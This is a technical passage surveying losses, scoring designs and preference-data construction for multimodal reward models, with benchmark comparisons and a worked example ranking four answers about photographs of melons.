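Cross-entropy stays the same when B and C swap places. This is fine for best-of-N selection but a drawback for GRPO, because it does little to teach the model the order of the lower candidates. Plackett–Luce does not automatically put more weight on first place, and in this example the mistake at the bottom increases the loss more than the one at the top.

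### Why the scores have no fixed zero

Adding 100 to every score multiplies every strength by the same number, which cancels out of each fraction. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 therefore give the same three losses as 2, 1 and 0. This holds for full rankings as well as pairs, so training on longer rankings does not by itself give the model an absolute scale.

A gap of 1 between two candidates' scores corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. But if all four answers to the shelf question are wrong, one still comes first, and it may score higher than a correct answer to another question. A developer who wants to reject every answer below some threshold needs extra information, such as labels that mark each answer as correct or incorrect.

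*BaseReward* tests a penalty that removes the free constant. The penalty is the square of the sum of the two scores, multiplied by a weight and added to the Bradley–Terry loss. Scores of 2.1 and 0.4 sum to 2.5, which gives a square of 6.25, while scores of 0.85 and −0.85 have the same gap but no penalty. Accuracy generally fell as the researchers raised the weight from 0 to 0.1. The penalty also would not have provided a useful threshold, because it centres every pair on zero, whether both answers are excellent or both are poor.

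### From pairwise accuracy to best-of-N accuracy

A scalar reward model trained only on pairs can still rank any number of candidates, and its rankings never contain a cycle. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, A must score higher than C. However, the model's accuracy on pairs may not carry over to larger sets, because it must score A above every rival, including close ones, to rank A first.

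Suppose A is the best of four candidates but loses to each of the other three in 25% of comparisons.

- If the three errors always happen together, A comes first 75% of the time.
- If they never happen together, at least one of them happens 75% of the time, and A comes first only 25% of the time.
- If they are independent, A comes first 42% of the time (0.75 cubed).

If a model has a pairwise accuracy of p when comparing the best of N candidates with each of the others, its best-of-N accuracy is at most p and at least 1 − (N − 1)(1 − p), or zero if that is negative. For pairwise accuracy alone to guarantee 75% on best-of-four, it would need to be at least 91.7%.

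For scalar models, the independent estimate is usually too low, because all three comparisons use the same score for A. If that score is too low, A tends to lose several comparisons at once. For example, a model that outputs random scores ranks A above each other candidate half the time, so the independent estimate is 0.5³ = 12.5%, but it ranks A first of the four 25% of the time.

Results on the video part of MR²Bench by Yang and colleagues fit this pattern. IXC-2.5-Reward was right on 74.0% of pairs. If its errors were independent, its best-of-four accuracy would be 40.5%, but it was 48.7%. Skywork-VL-Reward reached 46.7% compared with a predicted 41.2%, and MM-RLHF-Reward reached 36.6% compared with 30.1%. Shared scores are probably not the only reason, because these pairwise accuracies cover all six pairs, and the best answer may be easier to recognise than the order of the middle ones.

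Results on MM-RLHF RewardBench also suggest that a scalar model's errors cluster in the same samples. In *BaseReward*'s figures, R1-Reward ranks 80.6% of pairs correctly and IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar model, ranks 71.2% correctly. But R1-Reward gets every pair right in 54.4% of samples and IXC-2.5-Reward in 50.0%, so the gap shrinks from more than nine points to about four. The percentages are consistent with 170 pairs in 46 samples, which is too few to establish the difference firmly.

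### Close rivals

The 75% in the example could also be an average. If A always beats C and D but beats B only 25% of the time, its average is still 75%, but it comes first only 25% of the time. A reward model can show this pattern if its training pairs mostly contrast good answers with bad ones. Once the gap between two scores reaches 5, the Bradley–Terry loss is below 0.01, and the pair has almost no further effect on training. The model then gets little training in distinguishing good answers from each other, which it must do to rank the best one first.

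Given the same candidates, cross-entropy on the whole set and Bradley–Terry on pairs both concentrate on the preferred response's close rivals. Suppose the preferred response, A, scores 2, while B scores 1 and C scores 0. A small training step under cross-entropy pushes B's score down 2.7 times as hard as C's. With the Bradley–Terry losses for A against B and A against C, the ratio is 2.3. Having close rivals in the data therefore probably matters more than the choice between these losses.

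Pairwise benchmarks may not reveal that a model has trouble ranking answers of similar quality. *BaseReward* compares a model trained on 300,000 text-only preference pairs with one trained on only the 63,000 pairs from the same source that differed most in quality. The second model scored one point lower on VL-RewardBench (56.1% against 57.1%), the same on MM-RLHF RewardBench and 2.7 points lower on Multimodal RewardBench. For pairwise judgement, that is a small loss when using about a fifth of the data. These results don't show whether the second model could also find the best of four good answers, which a developer should test before discarding pairs of similar quality.

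### How R1-Reward learned to compare two answers

A generative judge has the additional problem that training fixes the form of its verdict as well as its preferences. R1-Reward was trained on preference pairs from existing collections, including MM-RLHF, VL-Feedback and RLHF-V, and learned to give only "1" or "2" as its verdict.

R1-Reward is trained first on written examples of the analysis and then with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues developed a version called StableReinforce for the second stage because the usual methods were unstable. Two of its components, pre-clipping and advantage filtering, limit the effect of extreme values on each training step. A consistency reward discourages outputs in which the analysis favours one response and the verdict names the other. The training pairs also become harder over time.

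The reinforcement learning stage made a clear difference on pairs. *BaseReward* compares R1-Reward with a version trained without that stage and with a scalar model trained on the same preference pairs. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Model | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward without reinforcement learning | 72.5 | 64.1 |
| R1-Reward | 82.2 | 71.4 |
| Scalar model, same pairs | 64.5 | 75.6 |

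Neither kind of model scores higher on both benchmarks. Much of the scalar model's deficit on Multimodal RewardBench comes from safety and bias, where it scored 42.9% against R1-Reward's 99.6%, and from coding, where it scored 49.3% against 79.6%. On visual question answering, the models differ by only about two points.

None of this training gives R1-Reward practice in choosing among four candidates, which may explain its poor results with direct selection. Longer reasoning or more pairs would not supply that practice. A developer who needs direct selection could train on a mix of prompts with two, three and four candidates, placing the best one in each position equally often, and then check that pairwise accuracy has not dropped.

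### Scoring all candidates in one run

The joint-scoring model from Yang and colleagues avoids the problem of the verdict's form, because it outputs one number for each candidate. With four answers to the shelf question, it works as follows:

1. The program puts the three photographs, the question and all four answers into one sequence, with a separator token between answers. This token has no other use, so the program can find exactly where each answer ends.
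2. The backbone processes the sequence once and produces a vector for every token. In Molmo2-4B, the main backbone, each vector contains 2,560 numbers.
3. The program takes the vector at the last token of each answer, which can contain information from the whole answer.
4. A small network with two layers, the value head, converts each of these four vectors into a score.
5. During training, cross-entropy compares the four scores with the label for the best answer.

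The researchers shuffled the answers in every training sample so that the model would not learn to prefer a position. They left the vision encoder unchanged and adapted the language model with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The full training set has 436,000 samples, 35% of them with more than two ranked candidates. The other 65% have only two, and for those the cross-entropy loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss.

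The backbone treats candidates differently depending on their order, because each token can attend to earlier tokens but not to later ones. If the order is A, B, C, D, the score for D can reflect the other three answers, while the score for A depends only on the photographs, the question and A itself. Shuffling during training discourages a general preference for one position, but the scores may still change with the order. A tester can check for this by scoring the set in four rotated orders, and can then average each candidate's scores. This takes four runs, the same number as scoring each candidate separately.

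Joint scores also need more care than separate ones when the candidates don't all fit in a single input. The loss compares only scores from the same run, so a developer cannot score ten candidates in two batches and simply merge the lists. With separate scoring, adding a candidate later takes only one more run.

However, joint scoring takes less computation. With four candidates, Yang and colleagues measured processing times up to 3.9 times lower on video and about 2.0 times lower on images. The reduction is larger when the visual input is long. For a question with six photographs at 729 tokens each, 126 tokens of text and four answers of 200 tokens each, separate scoring processes 18,800 tokens and joint scoring 5,300, a ratio of about 3.5. With one photograph, the ratio is about 2.5. A program that scores candidates separately can avoid much of the extra computation by storing the processed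 photographs and question and reusing them for each candidate.

### Joint scoring compared with separate scoring

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches by training models on the same subset of 73,000 samples, using cross-entropy for joint scoring and Bradley–Terry for separate scoring. The table also includes each backbone as a generative judge without reward training. The last two benchmarks measure best-of-four accuracy and the others pairwise accuracy, all in percent.

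| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF RewardBench | VideoRewardBench | MR²Bench-Image | MR²Bench-Video | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B, joint | 62.1 | 73.8 | 88.8 | 64.3 | 52.5 | 47.1 | 64.8 |
| Molmo2-4B, separate | 57.7 | 61.9 | 64.7 | 60.8 | 41.2 | 37.6 | 54.0 |
| Molmo2-4B, backbone as judge | 59.6 | 61.8 | 73.5 | 58.2 | 61.7 | 43.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, joint | 63.6 | 71.2 | 84.7 | 64.9 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 65.1 |
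| Qwen3-VL-4B, separate | 67.4 | 73.5 | 88.8 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 40.6 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, backbone as judge | 61.4 | 65.9 | 80.0 | 64.9 | 60.8 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

With Molmo2-4B, joint scoring beats separate scoring on every benchmark, by 10.8 points on average. With Qwen3-VL-4B, separate scoring wins on all three pairwise image benchmarks, but joint scoring wins on pairwise video and on both best-of-four benchmarks. On best-of-four with images, joint scoring gets 58.8% and separate scoring 49.6%. A developer who tested Qwen3-VL-4B only on image pairs would have chosen separate scoring, which is worse at finding the best of four responses.

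The large average gap on Molmo2-4B probably overstates the benefit of joint scoring, because the separate-scoring baseline was weak. It did worse on average than its own backbone without reward training, so something in its training may have gone wrong.

On best-of-four with images, neither joint-scoring model beat its backbone, although joint scoring took one run per question and the backbone needed six comparisons. Training on all 436,000 samples raised the Molmo2-4B model from 52.5% to 62.5%, only 0.8 points above its backbone. On video, the model trained on the full set scored 50.7%, compared with 43.2% for the backbone. For ranking four answers about an image, the main demonstrated advantage of this training is therefore speed.

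The joint and separate scoring models were also trained with different losses, so it is unclear how much of the difference between them comes from comparing the candidates and how much from learning to pick a winner from a set. A separate-scoring model trained with cross-entropy on whole sets would help distinguish the two effects. Training it would mean running it once per candidate and computing a single loss from the four scores.

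For the joint-scoring model, Yang and colleagues changed only the loss. Cross-entropy averaged 64.8% and Plackett–Luce 63.8%, and they suggest that learning to identify the best response works better than modelling the full order. The individual benchmarks give little support for this. Cross-entropy's advantage comes mostly from VL-RewardBench (62.1% against 55.9%), where there are only two candidates, and Plackett–Luce was better on VideoRewardBench (67.5% against 64.3%). On the best-of-four benchmarks, the two losses scored almost the same: 52.5% for cross-entropy and 51.7% for Plackett–Luce on images, and 47.1% and 47.3% on video.

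In the same model, best-of-four accuracy on images ranged from 42.5% to 52.5% depending on the activation function in the value head, a simple formula applied between its two layers. A one-point difference between two losses is therefore no basis for choosing one. The variation across activation functions also weakens the image evidence for joint scoring, which led by 11.3 and 9.2 points. The video evidence is stronger because the activation function changed accuracy by only 1.4 points, while joint scoring led by 9.5 and 6.9.

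### The same rankings with different losses

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the loss, using reward models for a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. The vision-language model GPT-5.6 Luna ranked sets of three, four or five frames from the robot's attempts by how close the task was to completion. One reward model learned from these rankings with the Plackett–Luce loss. Another learned with the Bradley–Terry loss from all the pairs each ranking implies (three pairs for three frames, ten for five). The robot then learned from the reward model's scores.

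Both versions used the same number of rankings per training round, the same frame sampling method and the same five random seeds. The table shows the trained robot's success rate in percent, with Plackett–Luce first and Bradley–Terry second. The last column is for Bradley–Terry with separate comparisons of two frames.

| Task | Rankings of 3 | Rankings of 4 | Rankings of 5 | Two frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
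| Drawer Open | 74 / 83 | 86 / 84 | 81 / 89 | 89 |
| Door Close | 40 / 44 | 48 / 52 | 54 / 47 | 39 |
| Button Press | 22 / 36 | 41 / 45 | 26 / 7 | 38 |

Bradley–Terry beat Plackett–Luce in six of the nine matched comparisons, and averaged 54.1% to Plackett–Luce's 52.4%. The largest gap favored Plackett–Luce, which scored 26% against 7% on pressing the button with rankings of five. Its p-value was 0.045 before correction for the number of comparisons and 0.405 after. Katkuri and colleagues treat this gap as a sign that keeping the whole ranking can help, but the other eight comparisons showed no such effect, so chance is at least as good an explanation.

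The study could have missed a moderate difference, because with five seeds the standard errors of the success rates ranged from about 3 to 22 points. When the robot learned from the simulator's true reward, it closed the door every time and pressed the button 88% of the time. These rates were well above those for any of the learned rewards, so the loss was not the main limit on the robot's performance.

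Katkuri and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that, with enough data, training with Plackett–Luce learns more from a ranking than training on separate pairs. Splitting a ranking of five into ten pairs treats the pairs as independent evidence, although one misplaced frame can make up to four of them wrong. The same review cites a study in which the split pairs worked better in practice and took less computation. These results assume that the rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, and a vision-language model's rankings may not.

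Document search appears to offer stronger evidence for training on whole lists. In *When Vision Meets Texts in Listwise Reranking*, Cai (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to sort search results that contain text and images. The model was trained first to rank text, then in a "pairwise" stage with images, and finally on whole lists of images with the Plackett–Luce loss. On INQUIRE, a benchmark of expert image searches, its score for placing relevant images near the top rose from 62.9 out of 100 to 63.2 after the pairwise stage and 69.0 after the list stage. On MMDocIR, which covers long documents with pictures, the share of queries with a correct first result rose from 69.1% to 69.3% and then 70.2%.

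These gains are better evidence for matching the training task to the final task than for any particular loss. The list stage was the first to train the model to sort images, which is what the benchmark measures. Cai describes the pairwise stage as teaching the model to judge each image's relevance independently, so it involved no comparison of pairs. Each stage also started from the previous stage's model and added new training data, so the gains do not show that Plackett–Luce is better than Bradley–Terry.

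### Comparing pairs without an order effect

Some developers prefer pairwise models even when they have to rank many candidates. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues argue that scoring each candidate separately with a Bradley–Terry model is risky in reinforcement learning, because training can amplify a negligible difference between two scores into a misleading signal. To judge how realistic the vehicles in generated driving videos look, they built a pairwise model whose result cannot depend on the order of the two pictures.

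The model converts each picture into a vector and passes the two vectors through the same small network twice, once in each order. This gives two numbers, s₁₂ and s₂₁, and the chance that the first picture is better is 1 / (1 + e^(−(s₁₂ − s₂₁) / 2)). If the numbers are 1.2 and −0.4, the chance is 69%. Swapping the pictures swaps the numbers, so the chance becomes 31%. This design ensures that the two chances add up to 100% for every pair.

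To rank 16 videos, the model compares all 120 pairs for each vehicle in each frame. A video wins a comparison only if the model gives it more than an 85% chance of being the better one, so neither of two nearly identical videos earns a win against the other. A video's reward is its share of wins, averaged over the vehicles with more weight on larger ones. The training data contain three versions of each vehicle, ranked by known levels of quality, and the researchers chose to split these rankings into pairs. They argue for pairwise comparison over separate scores, but they do not address training on whole sets.

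The table compares this design with the others. "Depends on the other candidates" means that adding or removing a candidate can change the score or win rate of the rest.

| Design | Cycles possible | Order can change the result | Depends on the other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scoring | No | No | No |
| Joint scoring | No, within one run | Yes | Yes |
| Pairwise model with built-in order swap | Yes | No | Yes |
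| Generative judge comparing pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Matching the objective to the data and the use

If the data contain only pairs, the cross-entropy, Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry losses are identical, so the developer doesn't need to choose between them. For larger sets, the intended use is a better guide than the small differences between published results. Cross-entropy is enough for best-of-N selection, and it needs only a label for the best candidate, which takes less work to collect than a full ranking. For GRPO, the order of the lower candidates also matters, so Plackett–Luce or Bradley–Terry on all pairs is the safer choice. If annotators could not agree on the order of the middle candidates, the developer can leave those pairs out of the Bradley–Terry sum, but the standard Plackett–Luce loss needs a complete order.

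The choice between joint and separate scoring deserves a test of its own, with four versions of the same backbone:

- separate scoring with Bradley–Terry on all pairs;
- separate scoring with cross-entropy on the whole set;
- joint scoring with Bradley–Terry on all pairs;
- joint scoring with cross-entropy on the whole set.

All four should be trained on the same sets of candidates, with at least three random seeds each, because even changing the activation function can shift the result by ten points. The original backbone should also be tested as a generative judge on the same tests, to show whether training improved on it. For multi-image use, the questions must require several images, because Yang and colleagues tested joint scoring only on single images and videos.

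## Building preference data that contain several images

To train a reward model on questions that need several images, developers need preference data for such questions, and this data is much scarcer than single-image data. They can have people rank or correct model answers, have another model judge the answers, or build pairs automatically from single-image data. Automatic construction costs least, but many of the resulting pairs only train a model to look at the right image, not to combine several.

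### Ranking, correction and model judgments

Human ranking covers the errors that models make, including ones nobody thought to construct, but it is slow. *Omni-Reward* used three annotators to label every pair in its benchmark, and discarded 23% of the items because of invalid criteria and another 15% because the annotators disagreed, more than a third in total. If ranking four answers about four photographs takes five minutes, three annotators need 1,250 hours between them to rank the answers to 5,000 questions. The typical fault of human rankings is disagreement, and discarding disputed pairs also removes many of the close comparisons that matter for best-of-N selection.

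Annotators can also correct an answer instead of comparing several, as they did for MMRB. Pairs of original and corrected answers mostly teach a reward model to spot a faulty step, not to tell right answers from wrong ones. Also, a person writes the corrected passages, while a model writes the rest of the answer.

Model judgments require only computation, but the judge's errors become wrong labels. LLaVA-Critic averaged 42.0% on the MMRB pairs, so it would have mislabelled more than half of them. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) describes two methods that need less computation. CLIP-DPO ranks answers by how well they match the image according to CLIP, a model that measures the similarity of an image and a text. CLIP reads at most 77 tokens of text and compares them with one image, so it is poorly suited to scoring a long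 answer about four photographs. AMP assumes that larger models give better answers, which is risky for questions that even the largest models usually get wrong.

Automatic methods often distort the image to get a worse answer. BPO, described in the same paper, uses the model's answer to the distorted image as the rejected one. *PEA-DPO* (2026) argues that many such changes are too coarse to remove exactly the detail that matters, while others require large models. With several images, a developer could distort only one, and would then know which image's evidence the rejected answer lacks.

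### Adding unrelated images to single-image questions

Liu, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *MIA-DPO*, introduced what they call the first DPO method for several images. It needs no annotators and no outside model:

1. The program takes a single-image question with a known answer, such as the colour of a car.
2. It adds unrelated images as a sequence of two to five, as a numbered grid of two to nine, or by laying one picture over another. The question now names its target, for example the car in Image 2.
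3. The model that is to be trained writes several answers. For each one, the program measures attention, the weight the model gives to each part of its input, and calculates the share of all image attention that falls on the target.
4. An answer becomes the rejected candidate if this share is no higher than a threshold. For sequences, the threshold is 0.7 with two images, 0.6 with three, and 0.5 with four or five.
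5. The known answer from the dataset becomes the preferred candidate.
6. A final filter removes answers the model itself found improbable, pairs with very different lengths, and pairs that hardly differ, such as "apple" and "apples". This removes about 5% of the data.

The method targets two errors. In sequence confusion, the model answers about the wrong image. In element interference, it mixes up details from different images, for example by giving the car in Image 2 the colour of a motorcycle in Image 3.

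Low attention to the target image does not prove that an answer is wrong. With four images, the program would reject a correct answer if only 45% of the attention fell on the target image, unless the wording nearly matched the known answer. Anyone who reuses the method for a reward model should also check each rejected answer against the known one.

LLaVA-v1.5's average on five multi-image benchmarks rose from 40.4% to 43.4%, and InternLM-XComposer2.5's rose from 53.6% to 57.9%. About half of InternLM's gain came from Mantis, where its accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Three methods that used single-image preference data lowered LLaVA's average to between 30.7% and 40.2%, so training on single-image preferences does not necessarily help with multi-image questions. On single-image benchmarks, LLaVA's average hardly changed and InternLM's fell by 0.7 points.

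These figures measure how well the trained models answer questions. A reward model could learn from the same pairs, but the gains do not show that it would judge responses better.

### From finding an image to combining images

In MIA-DPO's data, one image holds the answer and the others are distractions. This can teach a model to find Image 2, but never requires it to compare Image 2 with Image 3. Better attention to the relevant image may still help with comparisons. After MIA-DPO training, InternLM-XComposer2.5's accuracy rose from 70.7% to 75.2% on NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about two photographs is true. LLaVA-v1.5's accuracy rose only from 52.1% to 54.2%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

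Two successors use more demanding pairs. *Zooming from Context to Cue* (2025) contrasts complete captions of an image sequence with damaged ones that omit an image, mix up the contents of two images or get a detail wrong. It also includes pairs about marked regions within an image. To reject the damaged captions, a model must consider every image and avoid confusing their contents, but it can still check the images one at a time.

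*S2H-DPO* (2026) arranges its preference pairs in three levels. Questions at the first level name an image, and those at the second ask for a comparison, for example between the first and third images. Questions at the third and hardest level ask for a caption of whichever image contains, say, a peacock. The model must search all the images to find the peacock, but the caption then depends on that image alone. The comparison questions are therefore closer to the kitchen shelf example, where no single photograph shows which object disappeared.

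A developer can sort questions by testing whether the backbone can answer them when given one image at a time. A question it can answer from a single image trains the reward model, at most, to find the relevant image. Only questions that the backbone can answer with all the images, but not with any one of them, are good evidence of combining information across images.

### Changing one fact in a caption

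Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, built training pairs without any preference labels. The preferred candidate is a caption from the web, and the rejected one is usually an edited copy. One edit changes "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Others replace the end of a caption with the end of another, or reorder its sentences and drop some. A small share of the rejected captions come from other images. A program made 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core. To make pairs of pictures, the researchers edited a prompt and had an image generator draw the original and edited versions from the same random starting point.

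The reward model is a single layer that turns vectors from the middle of a frozen Qwen3-VL backbone into a score. With the 2-billion-parameter backbone, training adjusts only 2,048 numbers.

The researchers show mathematically why edits of the same caption should work better as rejected captions than captions of other images. Suppose captions about horses are 40 times as common for this photograph as for photographs in general. If the rejected captions come from other photographs, the ideal score for a caption about horses is the natural logarithm of 40, about 3.7. If true and false captions occur in the same proportions for every topic, those proportions cancel out, and the caption with the blue fence also gets 3.7, because the model has learned to score a caption's topic but not its accuracy.

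When the rejected caption is an edited copy of the chosen one, both have the same topic and differ only in the edited fact. If 90% of the original captions are correct and every edit makes a correct caption wrong or a wrong caption correct, the ideal reward gap between the correct and wrong versions is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2.

The experiments are consistent with this argument but support it only weakly. A model trained only on captions of other images got 99% of its training pairs right but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, compared with 56.3% for the untrained model and 58.2% for a model trained on same-image edits. The 0.4-point drop from the untrained model is smaller than the standard error of about 0.7 points. The edit-trained model's advantage over the caption-trained model comes largely from the safety and bias category, where it scored 45.1% and the caption-trained model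 scored 22.4%. Li, Fan and colleagues found that response length drives the scores in this category. It makes up about 11% of the pairs, so the gap there is large enough to account for the whole difference between the two trained models.

When a prompt contains several images, a rejected response that describes another of those images is more useful than one that describes an unrelated image. The chosen and rejected responses then both match the topics in the prompt, so the model has to work out which image the question refers to. *S2H-DPO*'s easiest pairs use rejected responses unrelated to the target image, so these pairs are more useful if the rejected responses describe another image in the prompt.

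### Edited captions compared with curated pairs

Li, Fan and colleagues also compared 15,000 edited pairs with 15,000 from RLAIF-V, a curated dataset whose judgments came from open-source models. The table gives accuracies in percent for the 2-billion-parameter model. The "five categories" column leaves out visual question answering and the length-driven safety and bias category. The last column leaves out the 326 of 1,247 VL-RewardBench pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V.

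| Training pairs | Part trained | Multimodal RewardBench | Five categories | VL-RewardBench | Without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with one edited detail | Scoring layer | 67.3 | 57.4 | 70.9 | 74.7 |
| Captions with mixed edits | Scoring layer | 68.2 | 58.4 | 67.9 | not reported |
| RLAIF-V | Scoring layer | 57.7 | 54.4 | 66.0 | 67.2 |
| RLAIF-V | Language model as well | 68.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 72.7 |

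With a frozen backbone, the edited captions beat RLAIF-V by three to four points on the five categories, but they also contained about 6 million tokens of text against 2.6 million. When the researchers trained the language model as well, RLAIF-V overtook the edits on those categories. In an earlier series, training the whole language model on edits gave only the 58.2% mentioned above, so edits may be better only when the backbone is frozen. Each result comes from a single run, and none compares edits with human labels.

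Errors planted by editing also differ from natural ones. The scoring models ranked a caption above a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but they could not identify the most truthful of 16 real captions. A developer should therefore add wrong answers that models produced. A program can label these too when the correct answer is known.

### Starting with text-only preferences

Text-only preference pairs are plentiful and can provide much of a generative judge's training. In *Scaling Generative Multimodal Reward Modeling via Multi-Stage Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained judges in three stages. The judges first learned from 40,000 text comparisons with written explanations. They then learned through reinforcement learning from 400,000 more that had only a label, while the parts of the model that process images stayed unchanged.

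The next stage used 20,000 multimodal comparisons, with GPT-5 captions in place of the images and videos. The judge then learned to reproduce its best caption-based explanations when given the images themselves. The last stage was reinforcement learning on 20,000 comparisons with real images and videos.

The table shows how leaving out parts of this method, called MSRL, changed its accuracy (in percent) on VL-RewardBench. The backbone has 8 billion parameters, and the baseline learned only from the multimodal pairs.

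| Training | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.2 | 74.5 | 68.2 | 66.6 |
| All stages | 75.4 | 78.2 | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| Without the text stage | 62.7 | 73.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Without reinforcement learning on captions | 73.2 | 76.3 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| Without the step from captions to images | 72.4 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 73.4 |
| Without the final image and video stage | 70.8 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 72.6 |

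Text contributed most, since leaving it out lowered average accuracy by 7.1 points. The average is a macro accuracy, which weights every category equally, and almost two thirds of the total gain came from the general category, which has 181 of the 1,247 pairs. The gain over the baseline shrinks from 9.3 to 6.4 points when categories are weighted by their number of pairs. The gain on hallucination, where a judge most needs to check the image, was 3.7 points.

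None of the rows is for a judge trained only on text. Even without the final stage, the judge learned from multimodal preference labels through the captions and saw images when it learned to reproduce its explanations. The text-only scalar model in *BaseReward* is closer to a direct test of text-only training. It reached 57.1% on VL-RewardBench, although the two studies are not strictly comparable.

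Wang, Huo and colleagues did not test questions about several separate photographs. A developer could extend the caption stage to such questions by writing one caption per photograph, so that the judge trains on comparing descriptions before it has to read the images. In the final stage, the judge should write these captions itself, as it does in MSRL, so that it has to use the photographs.

### A worked example with four photographs

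Suppose four photographs of a market stall show 12, 9, 4 and 3 melons, in that order. The question is "Between which two consecutive photographs does the number of melons fall most?" An annotator counts the melons, and a program writes a correct answer, then edits it to make three wrong ones.

| Candidate | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | Between the second and third photographs. The number of melons goes from 12 to 9, then to 4, then to 3, so the largest drop is five. | None |
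| B | Between the second and third photographs. The number of melons goes from 12 to 10, then to 4, then to 3, so the largest drop is six. | Right answer, false reasoning |
| C | Between the first and second photographs. The number of melons goes from 12 to 9, then to 4, then to 3, so the largest drop is three. | Wrong relation between images |
| D | Between the first and second photographs. The number of melons goes from 12 to 4, then to 9, then to 3, so the largest drop is eight. | Wrong image: second and third confused |

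A full ranking needs a written rule. If the rule puts responses with a correct final answer first and breaks ties by the number of correct counts, the ranking is A, B, C, D, which yields six preference pairs.

| Preferred over rejected | What separates them | Can the text alone decide? |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | The count in the second photograph | No |
| A over C | The comparison of the drops | Yes, C contradicts itself |
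| A over D | The order of the photographs | No |
| B over C | The final answer | Yes, C contradicts itself |
| B over D | The final answer | No |
| C over D | The number of correct counts | No, the text favours D |

The preference for C over D is the most doubtful label because both final answers are wrong. A developer who only wants to select correct answers can leave it out.

Swapping the second and third photographs makes the data much harder to exploit. The counts are now 12, 4, 9 and 3, so D is correct. C has the right final answer but false reasoning, and A and B are wrong, with two correct counts each. The ranking becomes D first, C second, and A and B tied for third. Five of the six pairs reverse, so a model that scores only the text will be right on exactly half of the ten comparisons that these five pairs give across the two orders.

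### Checking length and authorship

All four answers have 27 words, so a reward model cannot use length to choose between them. In a larger dataset, the developer should measure how often the longer candidate is preferred, and balance the pairs until this is close to 50%. The developer has to check each type of question separately. If preferred answers are usually longer for counting questions and shorter for colour questions, the overall rate can be 50% while a reward model learns both patterns.

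A pair of equal-length candidates can still be unfair if different authors wrote them. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a scoring model to prefer human captions to a captioning model's captions of the same images. It scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, because it had learned to recognise human writing. When the training pairs instead consisted of a captioning model's caption and an edited copy of it, the score was 68.9%.

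MIA-DPO's pairs carry this risk because the preferred answer comes from a dataset and the rejected one from the model. A developer can instead use a correct answer from the same model as the preferred one, or have another model reword every candidate without changing its claims. As a final check, a classifier given the candidates without the question or images should score close to 50% on pairs from new questions. Self-contradictory answers like C need a separate check, because their contradictions are real errors that a classifier can detect from the text alone.

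## Using the scores to select answers and train models

A reward model's errors cause different problems in best-of-N selection, DPO and GRPO. When Yang and colleagues used their joint-scoring model for GRPO, open-ended answers improved, but accuracy on multi-image questions hardly changed. For multi-image questions with known answers, a developer can check responses with rules instead of a reward model.

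### Selecting one answer

If a question has one correct answer, selection succeeds whenever a candidate with that answer ranks first, so the order among correct candidates doesn't matter. The errors that matter are wrong answers with very high scores, and the candidates are more likely to include one as their number, N, grows. Suppose 2% of a model's answers have a flaw that the reward model scores highly, and such an answer always ranks first when there is one. Best-of-8 then returns a flawed answer to 15% of prompts, and best-of-64 to 73%. A developer should therefore measure the accuracy of the selected answers at several values of N before choosing N.

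The candidates usually come from a single model. In the image-generation tests by Hu and colleagues, judges were less accurate on pairs from the same system, but in the reasoning tests their accuracy did not consistently drop on such pairs. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 78.7% of same-model reasoning pairs and 79.8% of pairs from different models, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on same-model pairs (70.5% against 65.4%). One likely reason is that two answers from one model can reach different conclusions, in which case one is wrong.

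### Labelling pairs for DPO

DPO applies the Bradley–Terry loss to the answering model itself. Each candidate's score is β × log(P / P₀), where P is the candidate's probability under the current model, P₀ is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant. The loss for each pair is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the preferred candidate's score minus the rejected one's. Training on a pair increases m, and the gradient of the loss with respect to m has size 1 / (1 + e^m). This is 0.5 at the start, when m is 0, and falls as m grows.

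A wrong label pushes the other way, and pushes harder as the model learns the correct preference. If 80% of the labels on similar pairs are right and the errors are random, the effects of right and wrong labels balance at m = log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. If only 55% are right, they balance at 0.20, so the model learns very little. A labeller that is right less than half the time, as most judges were on MMRB, would train the model towards the worse answers.

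Systematic errors do more damage than random ones. If a reward model always confuses the second and third photographs, it will mislabel most pairs that depend on their order, and the answering model will learn the same confusion even if the reward model labels more pairs.

A developer can filter out some of a generative judge's random errors by having it judge each pair in both orders and keeping only the pairs that get the same verdict. If the judge is right 70% of the time in each order and its errors are independent, this would keep 58% of the pairs, and 84% of their labels would be correct. With a scalar reward model, the developer can drop pairs whose scores are close, but neither filter removes systematic errors.

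Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that turning a scored group into one pair also discards the other candidates and ignores the size of the gaps between their scores. Their method weights every candidate by its share of the group's total strength, as in the cross-entropy loss, minus 1/N. At the simplest setting, scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 give weights of about 0.14, 0.04, −0.08 and −0.09. The method outperformed existing preference methods on two image generators, but they did not test it on models that answer questions about images.

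### How GRPO turns scores into training

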